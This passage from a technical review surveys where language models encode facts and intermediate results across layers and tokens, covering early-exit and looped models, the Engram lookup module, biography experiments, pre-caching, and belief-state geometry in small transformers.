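In LayerSkip, applying the loss to every layer at every training step slowed learning and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues applied it to only a few layers at a time or introduced it gradually from the top layer down. Massoli and colleagues saw neither problem, but their models only had to recall facts and completed a full pass through the block before the first exit. A low layer in LayerSkip has to predict the next word while also preparing information for the layers above it, and these two tasks may compete for space in the residual stream.

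An early-exit loss rewards a model for reaching answers in early layers, but it doesn't guarantee that intermediate facts will also appear early. A model that has to name Bob's mother's boss by layer 10 can encode who his mother is in a still lower layer, but it can also memorise the answer as a single fact, as in Hubinger's objection to speed priors.

### Looped models trained on ordinary text

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models of practical size with a reward at every loop. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run a block of 24 or 48 layers four times. After each loop, a small gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The loss for each token is

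Σₜ p(t) × loss(t) − β × H(p),

where p(t) is the probability of stopping after loop t, loss(t) is the prediction loss at that point, and β sets the strength of the last term. H(p) is the entropy of the gate's choices, which is highest when all loops are equally likely. Without this term, the gate tends to settle on the last loop. Later loops predict a little better at first, so the gate gives them more weight, and the extra training then improves them further.

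Zhu and colleagues chose the entropy term because it keeps the early loops in use without favouring them. They trained the gate to balance the benefit of another loop against the added computation only in a second phase, after freezing the rest of the model. The penalty on computing steps could therefore affect when the model stopped, but not where it had learned to retrieve facts.

Although every loop contributed to the training loss, the smaller Ouro model needed three loops to reach its best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It scored 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after three or four. Massoli and colleagues' twins had almost everything after the first loop. However, the tasks differ, since exam questions often require more than a single fact, and so does the training, because Ouro's gate weights the loops unequally.

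A test of Ouro's cache also suggests that the model encodes important information late. When a transformer generates text, it keeps a cache of the information that attention reads from earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one loop's share of this cache during generation. The smaller model's score on grade-school maths problems stayed at about 79% with the share from the fourth and last loop, but dropped to 19% with the share from the first. The drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar setup, because the model had not trained with a reduced cache.

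Zhu and colleagues also trained small models on invented facts to find out why looping helps. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran once or four times, but looped models were better at using what they had learned. In one task, models had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression without writing out the steps. For expressions with 24 operations, a 3-layer model scored 11% when it ran once and 92% when it ran four times. A model with 12 separate layers, which does as much computing as the looped one, scored 35%. Looping also reduced the number of training examples a 6-layer model needed to learn three-hop questions.

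Looping saves parameters but also reduces the need to retrieve facts early, because a looped model can look up the same stored facts again on its next pass. To name the boss of Bob's mother, for example, it doesn't have to identify his mother in a low layer just because the weights that store her boss are in the middle of the network.

Theory suggests that the fastest way to follow a chain of facts need not take the links in order. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised looped transformer can follow a chain in a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of its length. The first loop joins single facts into two-step links, the second joins those into four-step links, and the third produces eight-step links. The network does this for all entities at once, which requires a width of twice the number of entities. The chain-following model that Massoli and colleagues studied instead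 advanced two or three steps per loop, so training doesn't necessarily find the faster parallel method.

### Building a lookup table into an early layer

Engineers can also make facts available early by placing a table of them in an early layer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a module, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. The paper notes that an ordinary transformer takes several layers to recognise a familiar name. In an example from earlier research, a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At "Wales", it represents the country in layers 1 and 2, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6.

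At each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It passes each sequence through eight hash functions, fixed calculations that turn any input into a number. These numbers select rows from large tables of learned vectors. Different sequences can select the same row, but they are unlikely to do so for all eight functions. Engram combines the rows and computes a key vector k and a value vector v from them.

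A gate then decides how much of the value to add to the residual stream. It compares the key with the token's current state h:

α = σ(h · k / √d),

where h and k have been rescaled to a standard size, d is their number of dimensions, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The module adds α × v, followed by a minor smoothing step across neighbouring tokens. If the retrieved memory doesn't suit the context, α can fall close to zero.

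Cheng and colleagues tested where such a module works best. In a 12-layer model, a single module at layer 2 reduced the prediction loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Layer 1 was worse, and the benefit shrank at higher layers. Their explanation is that before the first round of attention the gate has too little context to judge what it retrieves, while by the higher layers the network has already done much of the computation that the lookup could have saved. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

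This is direct evidence that early access to some stored information is useful. But the information is available early in the network because the designers put it there. Training set the contents of the tables and the behaviour of the gate, but couldn't move the lookup to another layer. Compression pressure doesn't explain the arrangement either. Enlarging the tables adds parameters with almost no extra computation, and Cheng and colleagues exempted the tables from weight decay in their large models.

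In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues used two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and 30 layers. Such models contain many alternative MLPs and run only a few for each token. In one model, they replaced some of these MLPs with 5.7 billion parameters of Engram memory at layers 2 and 15. Both models used the same training text and the same amount of computation.

Using the logit lens, Cheng and colleagues found that the Engram model's predictions approached their final form in lower layers than the comparison model's did. They also compared the models with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in similar ways. At the last token of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the comparison model. They conclude that the memory makes the network effectively deeper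 because it frees the early layers for other work. The similarity of activations supports this, but doesn't establish that the two layers have the same function.

The benchmark results fit the same explanation:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about little-known entities | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
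| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

BBH improved more than PopQA or TriviaQA, which suggests that the tables do more than help the model remember, since better memory alone should help most on the purely factual tests. Cheng and colleagues also found large gains in retrieving several details from long texts, which they attribute to attention no longer having to assemble common phrases. A better division of parameters could also improve results for other reasons. Among smaller models with a fixed number of parameters, the best ones gave the tables 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any one token.

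DeepSeek later used Engram in its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, again in the second and fifteenth blocks of layers. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Engram tables take up 40% of the model's stored size. Setting the tables to zero reduced the model's PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52%. The answers remained well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

This loss is consistent with the gain of only 0.2 points on PopQA in the earlier comparison. Removing the tables from a finished model shows how much it relies on them, while training a model without them shows whether it could have stored the facts elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues' ordinary model evidently stored about as many of these facts without the tables. When they switched off the memory in their own Engram model, it likewise kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81–93% on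 reading comprehension, where the answers are in the text.

Chen and colleagues also examined when the gate uses the tables. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Word sequences common in their text sample generally had smaller gate values than rare ones, though the value for the same sequence could vary widely with context. So the tables matter most for rare names, even though common phrases account for many more lookups.

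Early lookup doesn't help with every task. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a memory of this kind to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. The memory raised the larger model's score for putting the steps of a laboratory procedure in order from 0.39 to 0.43. But combining it with a light form of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on questions about procedures from 0.60 to 0.39, while fine-tuning alone left it at 0.60. The effects also depended on which layer received the memory.

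The main limitation for two-hop questions is that Engram looks up table rows by the words in the text. It can retrieve something about Bob as soon as the model reads his name, and possibly about the phrase "Bob's mother" if it is common enough. But if the model works out that Bob's mother is Alice, her name still isn't in the text, so Engram can't look up facts about her. The model has to find her boss in its ordinary layers or write her name out first.

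## Whether facts are encoded early in the text, before they are needed

Without a built-in lookup like Engram's, a transformer has to learn from its training text whether to retrieve Bob's employer when it processes his name or only when the employer is needed. In controlled experiments, which one it learns depends heavily on how the training text presents the facts.

### Moving facts to a person's name

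Allen-Zhu and Li's *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023) is an earlier paper in the same series as their work on capacity. They trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the sentences always came in that order.

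The models memorised these biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions about one half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Even a model with 682 million parameters failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

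Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to find where the models encoded the facts. Position-based probes read the last layer at six points in a biography, each immediately before one of the facts. They could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the point just before its name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. By then the model had read the person's birth date, birth city, university and degree subject, and it had apparently learned to infer the employer from those details, which are missing from a question that contains only the person's name.

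Query-based probes read the last layer after an input that contains only the person's name. Their accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on the test questions, which suggests that fine-tuning works only if the model has already linked the facts to the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies by rewording the sentences, shuffling them, or both. The table gives the position-based probe's accuracy in predicting the employer before the biography has stated any fact, and the average score on questions about all six facts.

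| Biographies of each person | Employer readable before the first fact | Test questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | About 2% | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 21% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 5.5% | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 97% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

With enough variation, a model encodes where Bob works even when it is about to state his birth date. The model therefore encodes the fact early in the text, but the experiment doesn't show how early in the layers this happens, because the probes read only the last layer.

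Varying some people's biographies can help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed, and probes showed that the model now linked their facts more directly to their names. Adding general text instead of biographies did not have this effect. Including questions about half of the people from the start of training also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6%, even with a single biography per person.

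*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for learning facts in a usable form. Internet text describes well-known people in many ways, which may explain why earlier studies found that pretrained models encode facts about people at their names.

### Why varied text might favour the name

One possible explanation is that, with varied text, linking a fact to the person's name takes the fewest bits. The data has 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so a date and a city together almost always identify one of the 100,000 people. In a biography with a fixed order, the model can therefore link the employer to these two facts without using the name. In shuffled biographies, any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations of the other five facts may come before the employer, and only the name always does. A single link from the name to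 one of 263 employers takes about 8 bits, whereas a separate link for each combination could take up to 32 times as many.

This explanation is an interpretation. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest only that varied text encourages a model to learn the structure of the facts instead of their wording, and they did not vary compression pressure. A shortage of parameters is an unlikely cause, because their model with 124 million parameters could store more than 40 times the information in the facts at 2 bits per parameter.

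The prediction loss alone may explain the effect of shuffling. In about a sixth of the shuffled biographies, the employer comes first, so the model can predict it only from the name. Learning the link between name and employer would lower the loss even for a model with unlimited storage.

Neither explanation accounts for another of Allen-Zhu and Li's results. When they kept the facts in a fixed order but used five wordings of each biography and repeated the full name in every sentence, probes could identify the employer 98.1% of the time before the first fact appeared. The employer never came first in these biographies, so the model could still have predicted it from the facts before it. Perhaps the link between name and employer is easier to learn by gradient descent when both are in the same sentence.

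### Preparing for later tokens

Knowing Bob's employer doesn't help a model predict the next token after "Bob was born on". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a model might still encode such information before it is useful. In pre-caching, the model learns to compute something because it helps predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later as well.

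Because attention lets later tokens read earlier ones, the prediction loss at token j depends on the computation at j and at every earlier token i:

training signal = Σⱼ (effect of the computation at j on the loss at j) + Σᵢ<ⱼ (effect of the computation at i on the loss at j).

The second sum trains a model to prepare for later predictions. Wu and colleagues remove it in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier tokens, but training no longer adjusts the computation at those tokens to help with later predictions. The myopia gap is how much higher the myopic model's loss is than a normally trained model's, and a large gap indicates that pre-caching matters.

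They first tested this on a task where preparation helps. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer transformer can do this by calculating each sine in the first layer when the number arrives, then adding up the ten results in the second. Without preparation, it would have to calculate all ten sines in a single layer.

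Normally trained models did prepare, since probes found the sine of each number after the first layer. Their loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. Myopic models had losses of 0.97 to 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero.

Each sine can be used at up to ten later positions, so this is a clear case of a network computing something once and reusing it. The models computed sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, when about 90% of the sines were never used. Skipping the unused sines would have saved no computing steps, since both layers run anyway.

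Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict and so leave computation available for the answer. Padding improved the accuracy of normally trained models, which reached 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers, but reduced that of myopic models on the same pairs from 39% to 5%.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier tokens at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

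Preparing for later tokens also seemed to make the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues trained another model that read earlier activations from the finished normal model and had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the signal from later tokens. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with model size. However, all the models started from normally trained weights, so some of the gap may reflect how well each size adapted to the new training. The training sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the experiments provide little evidence about facts that a model needs several pages later.

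### Facts that appear early because the weights are shared

A fact can appear before it is needed in a third way, because a transformer uses the same weights at every token. If training leads the weights to compute something at one token, they may also compute it at other tokens where it has no immediate use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

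Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal for a given piece of information at a given token into three parts. The direct part comes from the information's effect on the next prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions. The shared part comes from computations that don't use the information at that token but change the same weights.

Rofin and colleagues applied this to a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so a model that predicts only the next move could ignore them for the time being. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance. The researchers repeated the training run and measured how far the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the signal each moved the activations towards their final encoding. For the squares with no immediate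 use, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached contribution and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared one, so sharing probably did more than pre-caching to make the model encode these squares.

Circuit sharing might also explain why models encode the employer early in the biographies. In shuffled text, a model has to retrieve the employer at "Bob works for", sometimes from the name alone. The same weights might then retrieve it at "Bob was born on" as a side effect, even if no later token uses that copy. Rofin and colleagues did not study the biographies, so this is a conjecture.

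Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap on text than Wu and colleagues did. Tiny models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times that of GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from the method. Before attention can read an earlier token, the network converts that token's activations into vectors called keys and values. In Wu and colleagues' version of myopic training, later tokens could still train the weights that make this conversion. Rofin and colleagues prevented this as well, which restricts the model more severely.

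On the children's stories, probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in normal and myopic models, so learning simple syntax did not require pre-caching. But partway through training, pre-caching began to affect the encoding of how far into the story a token was.

Rofin and colleagues could not repeat the training on a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Instead, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many separate features, then removed one feature at a time and compared how much this changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. Features that mostly affected later predictions, or mostly affected the next one, were more likely than others to concern code and other formal text.

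Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's current activations. The features with the strongest effects on later tokens contributed less to this map than other features did. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But a model can encode a fact for later use without predicting any particular word. For example, encoding Bob's employer for use in a later sentence may not help a linear map predict the next five tokens.

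### Planning in larger models

Other researchers look for cases where a model has chosen a later word and adjusts the words before it to fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned had a feature for a coming word such as "accountant", and this feature caused them to write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

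How far ahead a model encodes information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar encoded information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded comparatively more about later tokens. Such information can be present without affecting the output, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "planning site" only for activations that pass an activation-patching test.

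The results on model size don't support the hypothesis that a shortage of parameters leads models to encode facts earlier in the text. If it did, smaller models should do more of this preparation than larger ones trained on similar text, but in both Pythia and Qwen-3, the larger models did more. Larger models also have more layers and wider activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage.

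### Sums that models leave until they write them out

Models often postpone computing intermediate results when they can write out their reasoning. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". After three worked examples, the models wrote out the steps and solved nearly all the problems. The value of B plays the same role as Bob's mother, except that the model has to calculate it from the text.

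Kudo and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems of this form, training a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer. Before a model began to write, even the best probe identified A only 18–26% of the time and B 29–67% of the time. Once it was writing, these figures rose to 93–100%. When a problem stated a value outright, such as "B = 2", probes on Qwen2.5-7B identified it perfectly before the writing began, so the format of the numbers doesn't explain the low scores.

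Putting the equations in a more convenient order made little difference. In "A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A, B = ?", a model can calculate A as soon as it has read the first equation. Yet probes on Qwen2.5-7B identified the value of A at most 49% of the time before the model began writing. The model may do part of the calculation while it reads, or it may encode the result in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

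Activation patching supports the conclusion that the model calculates late. In Qwen2.5-7B, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement with those from a different problem. This had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote, whereas replacing the activations at the same equation in the written reasoning changed it. Other model families depended slightly more on the activations in the problem statement.

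On the deadline account, a model that is about to write out "B = 2 + 3" gains little by adding the numbers beforehand, because it has all its layers available again for each step. The worked examples also showed the models that they would have room to write out the steps. The main results therefore don't show when the same models would calculate B if they had to answer immediately.

The models also seem to have done less computation on results the answer didn't require. Kudo and colleagues added an irrelevant equation, such as "C = 4 + 5", to some problems. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B could read C at most 44% of the time before the model began writing, and at most 24% afterwards.

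A model may retrieve a stored fact earlier in the text than it calculates a new result. Kudo and colleagues note that in earlier research on sports questions, probes could predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. They suggest that a model can answer such questions from facts or common sense without writing out its reasoning. The probes in that earlier research struggled on a logic task that, like the arithmetic, required the model to work out the answer.

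## What small models keep and discard when they track hidden states

Keeping a fact encoded takes up space in the residual stream, so we might expect a model with narrow activations to drop facts once it no longer needs them. Testing this requires knowing exactly what the model needs at each token. Researchers can't work that out for ordinary text, but they can for data from a simple random process.

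### Belief states

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair, and the other comes up heads with probability 0.9. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin is the biased one:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

A second head raises the probability that the coin is biased to 0.76, so the chance that the next toss is heads is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.8. If the third toss is tails, the probability of bias falls to 0.39. Two heads and a tail in any other order would give the same result. An observer who knows only this probability can predict future tosses as well as one who remembers every toss so far.

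This number is a simple belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. "Belief" here means only such a distribution, not holding a statement true.

The coin stays the same throughout, but in a hidden Markov model the hidden state can change with every token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and may start at any of the three. After seeing a single 1, an observer should assign a probability of 2/3 to it being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to it being the random bit. If the next token is also a 1, the observer can tell that the first was the fixed 1, because the random bit is always followed by a 0.

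In general, an observer who sees token x updates the belief b, written as a row of probabilities, to

b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x)),

where the table T(x) lists, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from one to the other while producing x.

A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. For example, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next both before any tokens appear and after "01", when the random bit is due. But after "01" the observer knows that the token after next will be 0, which the observer could not know at the start.

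### Where transformers encode their beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with 4 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. They trained the transformers only to predict the next token. They then calculated the correct belief about the hidden state for every possible input and fitted a linear probe from the activations to these beliefs.

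Their first process has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The linear map recovered this pattern from the last layer, even when Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

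The second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. This time the last layer did not contain the full pattern, but a map from the activations of all the layers together recovered it. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the correct ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the model was encoding more than its next prediction.

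The last layer can lose distinctions that don't affect the next token, because later positions don't attend to its output. Lower layers have to keep those distinctions if they are needed to predict later tokens. Csordás and colleagues found the same division in Llama, where the upper half of the layers mostly served the current prediction. The model's beliefs were spread over several layers, so this doesn't show that it works them out in the first ones.

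One reason to expect some delay is that a transformer can't update its beliefs one token at a time. Bayes' rule starts from the previous belief, but a finished belief in the top layer at one token can't enter the bottom layer at the next. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer gets round this. Its attention rebuilds an approximate belief at each token from all the earlier ones:

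approximate belief = starting belief + sum of a separate correction for each token.

The correction for a token shrinks by a constant factor with each position of distance. In one process, the factor was 0.55, so a token ten positions back counted for about 0.25% as much as a new one. The MLP then brings the approximation close to the correct belief.

This approximation would quickly become inaccurate for the two coins. One head raises the probability of bias by 0.14, so two heads would give 0.79 instead of 0.76, and four would give more than 1. The approximation ignores interactions between tokens, so the MLP has to correct it. In this small model, the full belief appears only at the end of the layer, after attention has collected the evidence.

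Later work by the same group extends this to data from several sources. In the blog post *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) mixed two three-state processes that use the same three tokens. Each sequence comes entirely from one of the two processes, so a predictor has to infer both which process is active and what state it is in, much as a reader might infer who wrote a text while following its argument.

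The correct belief multiplies the probability that each process is active by the probabilities its states would have if it were. If the first process has a probability of 0.8, and its three states would have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if it were active, their entries in the combined belief are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The second process's entries add up to the remaining 0.2 and shrink towards zero as evidence for the first accumulates.

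Ray and colleagues could read these combined beliefs from every layer of a four-layer transformer except the first. After the third layer, a linear map reached an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The structure was cleanest when training started from small weights. The researchers describe these results as initial. They used AI systems to help design and run the experiments. The beliefs appeared before the last layer, but the experiment didn't vary compression pressure.

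### How many dimensions the beliefs need

Activation width puts pressure on a model only if the beliefs need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how many dimensions a model uses when more are available. They ran five independent processes at once and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, so the tokens themselves did not show that the process had parts.

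Each process has three hidden dimensions, but only two can vary because of the way beliefs are normalised. A model can represent the five beliefs jointly or separately, which requires

jointly: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

separately: 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

Both representations allow equally good predictions if the processes are independent once the tokens are known. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 by the end. Activations for the five processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, as expected if the model represents each process separately.

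The main model's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but a model with 480 also had a strong bias towards representing the processes separately. A narrow residual stream therefore doesn't explain the separation. Weight decay doesn't either, because Shai and colleagues didn't use any. They found the separation already in the token vectors, before the first layer. Those vectors capture only what a single token indicates about each process, and the model still has to combine that with the earlier tokens.

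They then made the separate representation inadequate by sometimes replacing a token with a random one. A genuine token gives information about all five processes, but a random one gives none, and an observer can't be sure which it is seeing. The correct beliefs about the processes therefore become linked, and ten dimensions can't represent the links. The models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly began to use more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

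Early in training, the models kept less information than they needed for optimal prediction. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward representing parts separately. Simple recurrent networks behaved similarly in some settings, so the bias may come partly from how gradient descent learns. Whatever its source, the models formed a compact representation first, and training to reduce prediction loss then enlarged it.

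Shai and colleagues' 2024 paper suggested that optimal prediction requires at least as many dimensions as the smallest generating process has hidden states. The 2026 result shows that a process made of independent parts can need fewer. This may also help explain how large models work within a limited width. Representing seven such parts jointly would take 2,186 dimensions, more than the 1,600 in the largest GPT-2, but representing them separately would take only 14. Shai and colleagues therefore expect frontier models to be under extreme pressure to use separate representations, though the models in their own experiments tended to use them even without that pressure.

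Other results point towards compact representations. Some random processes need infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but only a few dimensions in a more general kind of model related to quantum mechanics. Simplex (2025) reports that networks trained on data from these processes represent the version with few dimensions. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* finds this in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, each time with a single linear map and an offset.

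### A coin that stops mattering

These experiments show that models can find compact representations, but not that they discard everything else. A count based on 95% of the variance can miss information that the model encodes weakly. A stricter test is to give a model information that it needs for a while and then never again.

A 2026 forum post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, tests whether models keep only what prediction needs. It extends the 2024 experiments with a random "coin" that affects the hidden state for some time and then becomes irrelevant. If models do keep only what they need, the coin's outcome should then disappear from the residual stream, but it was still there long after it had stopped mattering.

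The author then removed the information about the coin's outcome by taking the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes and deleting the activations' component along that direction. Accuracy didn't change, so the model wasn't using the information. The same deletion sharply increased the loss when the coin still mattered, which shows that the method could remove something the model relied on.

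The author then put the model under pressure by narrowing the residual stream, expecting it to drop the outcome, but narrowing alone did not have this effect. The narrower models lost some outcomes, starting with the oldest, only when the author trained models of different widths on many coins.

The post attributes the failure of narrowing to attention. The tokens that reveal the coin's outcome remain in the context, so a model can reread them at any later token and doesn't have to carry the outcome forward. The approximate beliefs that Piotrowski and colleagues found also come from rereading earlier tokens. The author suggests repeating the test on a state-space model, which has to carry information forward in a fixed-size state and can't look back. Another test would be to block attention to the tokens that reveal the outcome once it stops mattering, and check whether the model stops representing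 it.

Rereading explains how a narrow model can encode the outcome, but not why it would keep doing so when there is no benefit. One possible reason is the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe. Weights that learn to read the coin while it matters may keep reading it afterwards, because the model would have to learn when to stop, and training does not push it to remove a harmless leftover.

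A single outcome also takes up very little space. One extra direction may fit easily into a stream with half its former width, whereas many coins have to share the space. If so, width acts like storage capacity, and limiting it has little effect until a model has more to hold than will fit. The order of forgetting is harder to interpret. The author takes it to mean that the models drop information by age and not by relevance alone. But the coins being compared are all equally irrelevant, so the comparison can't show whether a model would drop a recent useless coin before an old useful one. Attention that weakens with distance could also produce the same order.

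This post is weaker evidence than the 2024 paper it builds on, which Shai and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a major peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. The post has a single author, studies toy models, uses code written with the AI system Claude, and has not been peer reviewed. Its main finding is still plausible, because it requires only that a model fail to remove something harmless.

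### Predicting optimally and representing minimally

A model must distinguish any two contexts that call for different beliefs if it is to predict optimally. For its representation to be minimal as well, it must treat contexts that call for the same belief alike. With the two coins, heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads both give a probability of 0.39. A model that also encodes the order of the tosses predicts just as well, but its representation isn't minimal.

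The linear maps test only whether the correct belief is present in the activations. A map that reads a two-dimensional belief from 64 dimensions ignores everything else in them, so it could recover the belief perfectly even if the model also retained a lot of information about old coins. Even the 11 dimensions in the 2026 experiments don't rule out some leftover information, if it accounts for little of the variance.

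The prediction loss likewise rewards a model for having the right belief and doesn't penalise it for keeping extra information. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress what they have read into a compact state. They add a training task in which the model predicts its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. In theory this pushes the internal states towards belief states, and they report more compact representations in practice. However, the task might not make the model discard an old coin's outcome, because an outcome that never changes is easy to predict.

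Leftover information can also look like preparation for later use. If a probe finds the identity of Bob's mother several pages after the last question about her, the model may be keeping it for another question, or it may be retrieving it again from her name in the text. Removing the information and checking whether later predictions change, as in the coin experiment, can help distinguish these cases.

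## Where facts become readable in pretrained models

With a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to work backwards from its answers. They choose a fact that the model can state, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Then they look for the tokens and layers where they can read the fact from the activations, or where altering the activations changes the answer.

### Attributes gathered at the end of a name

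Research from 2022 and 2023 located much of factual recall in the lower and middle layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for a subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. In GPT-2, restoring the MLP activations in the middle layers did the most to recover the answer.

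Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) divided recall into three steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", MLPs in the lower layers first add attributes of the tower, such as its city and its height, to the residual stream at "Tower", the last token of the name. Information about the relation, here location, then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in higher layers copy the matching attribute, Paris, from "Tower" to that last token.

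On this account, the model gathers the attributes before it reaches the part of the text that determines which one is needed. They are available early in the text and in fairly early layers, and every later token can read them from the same place. Of the observations of pretrained models, this is the closest to the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

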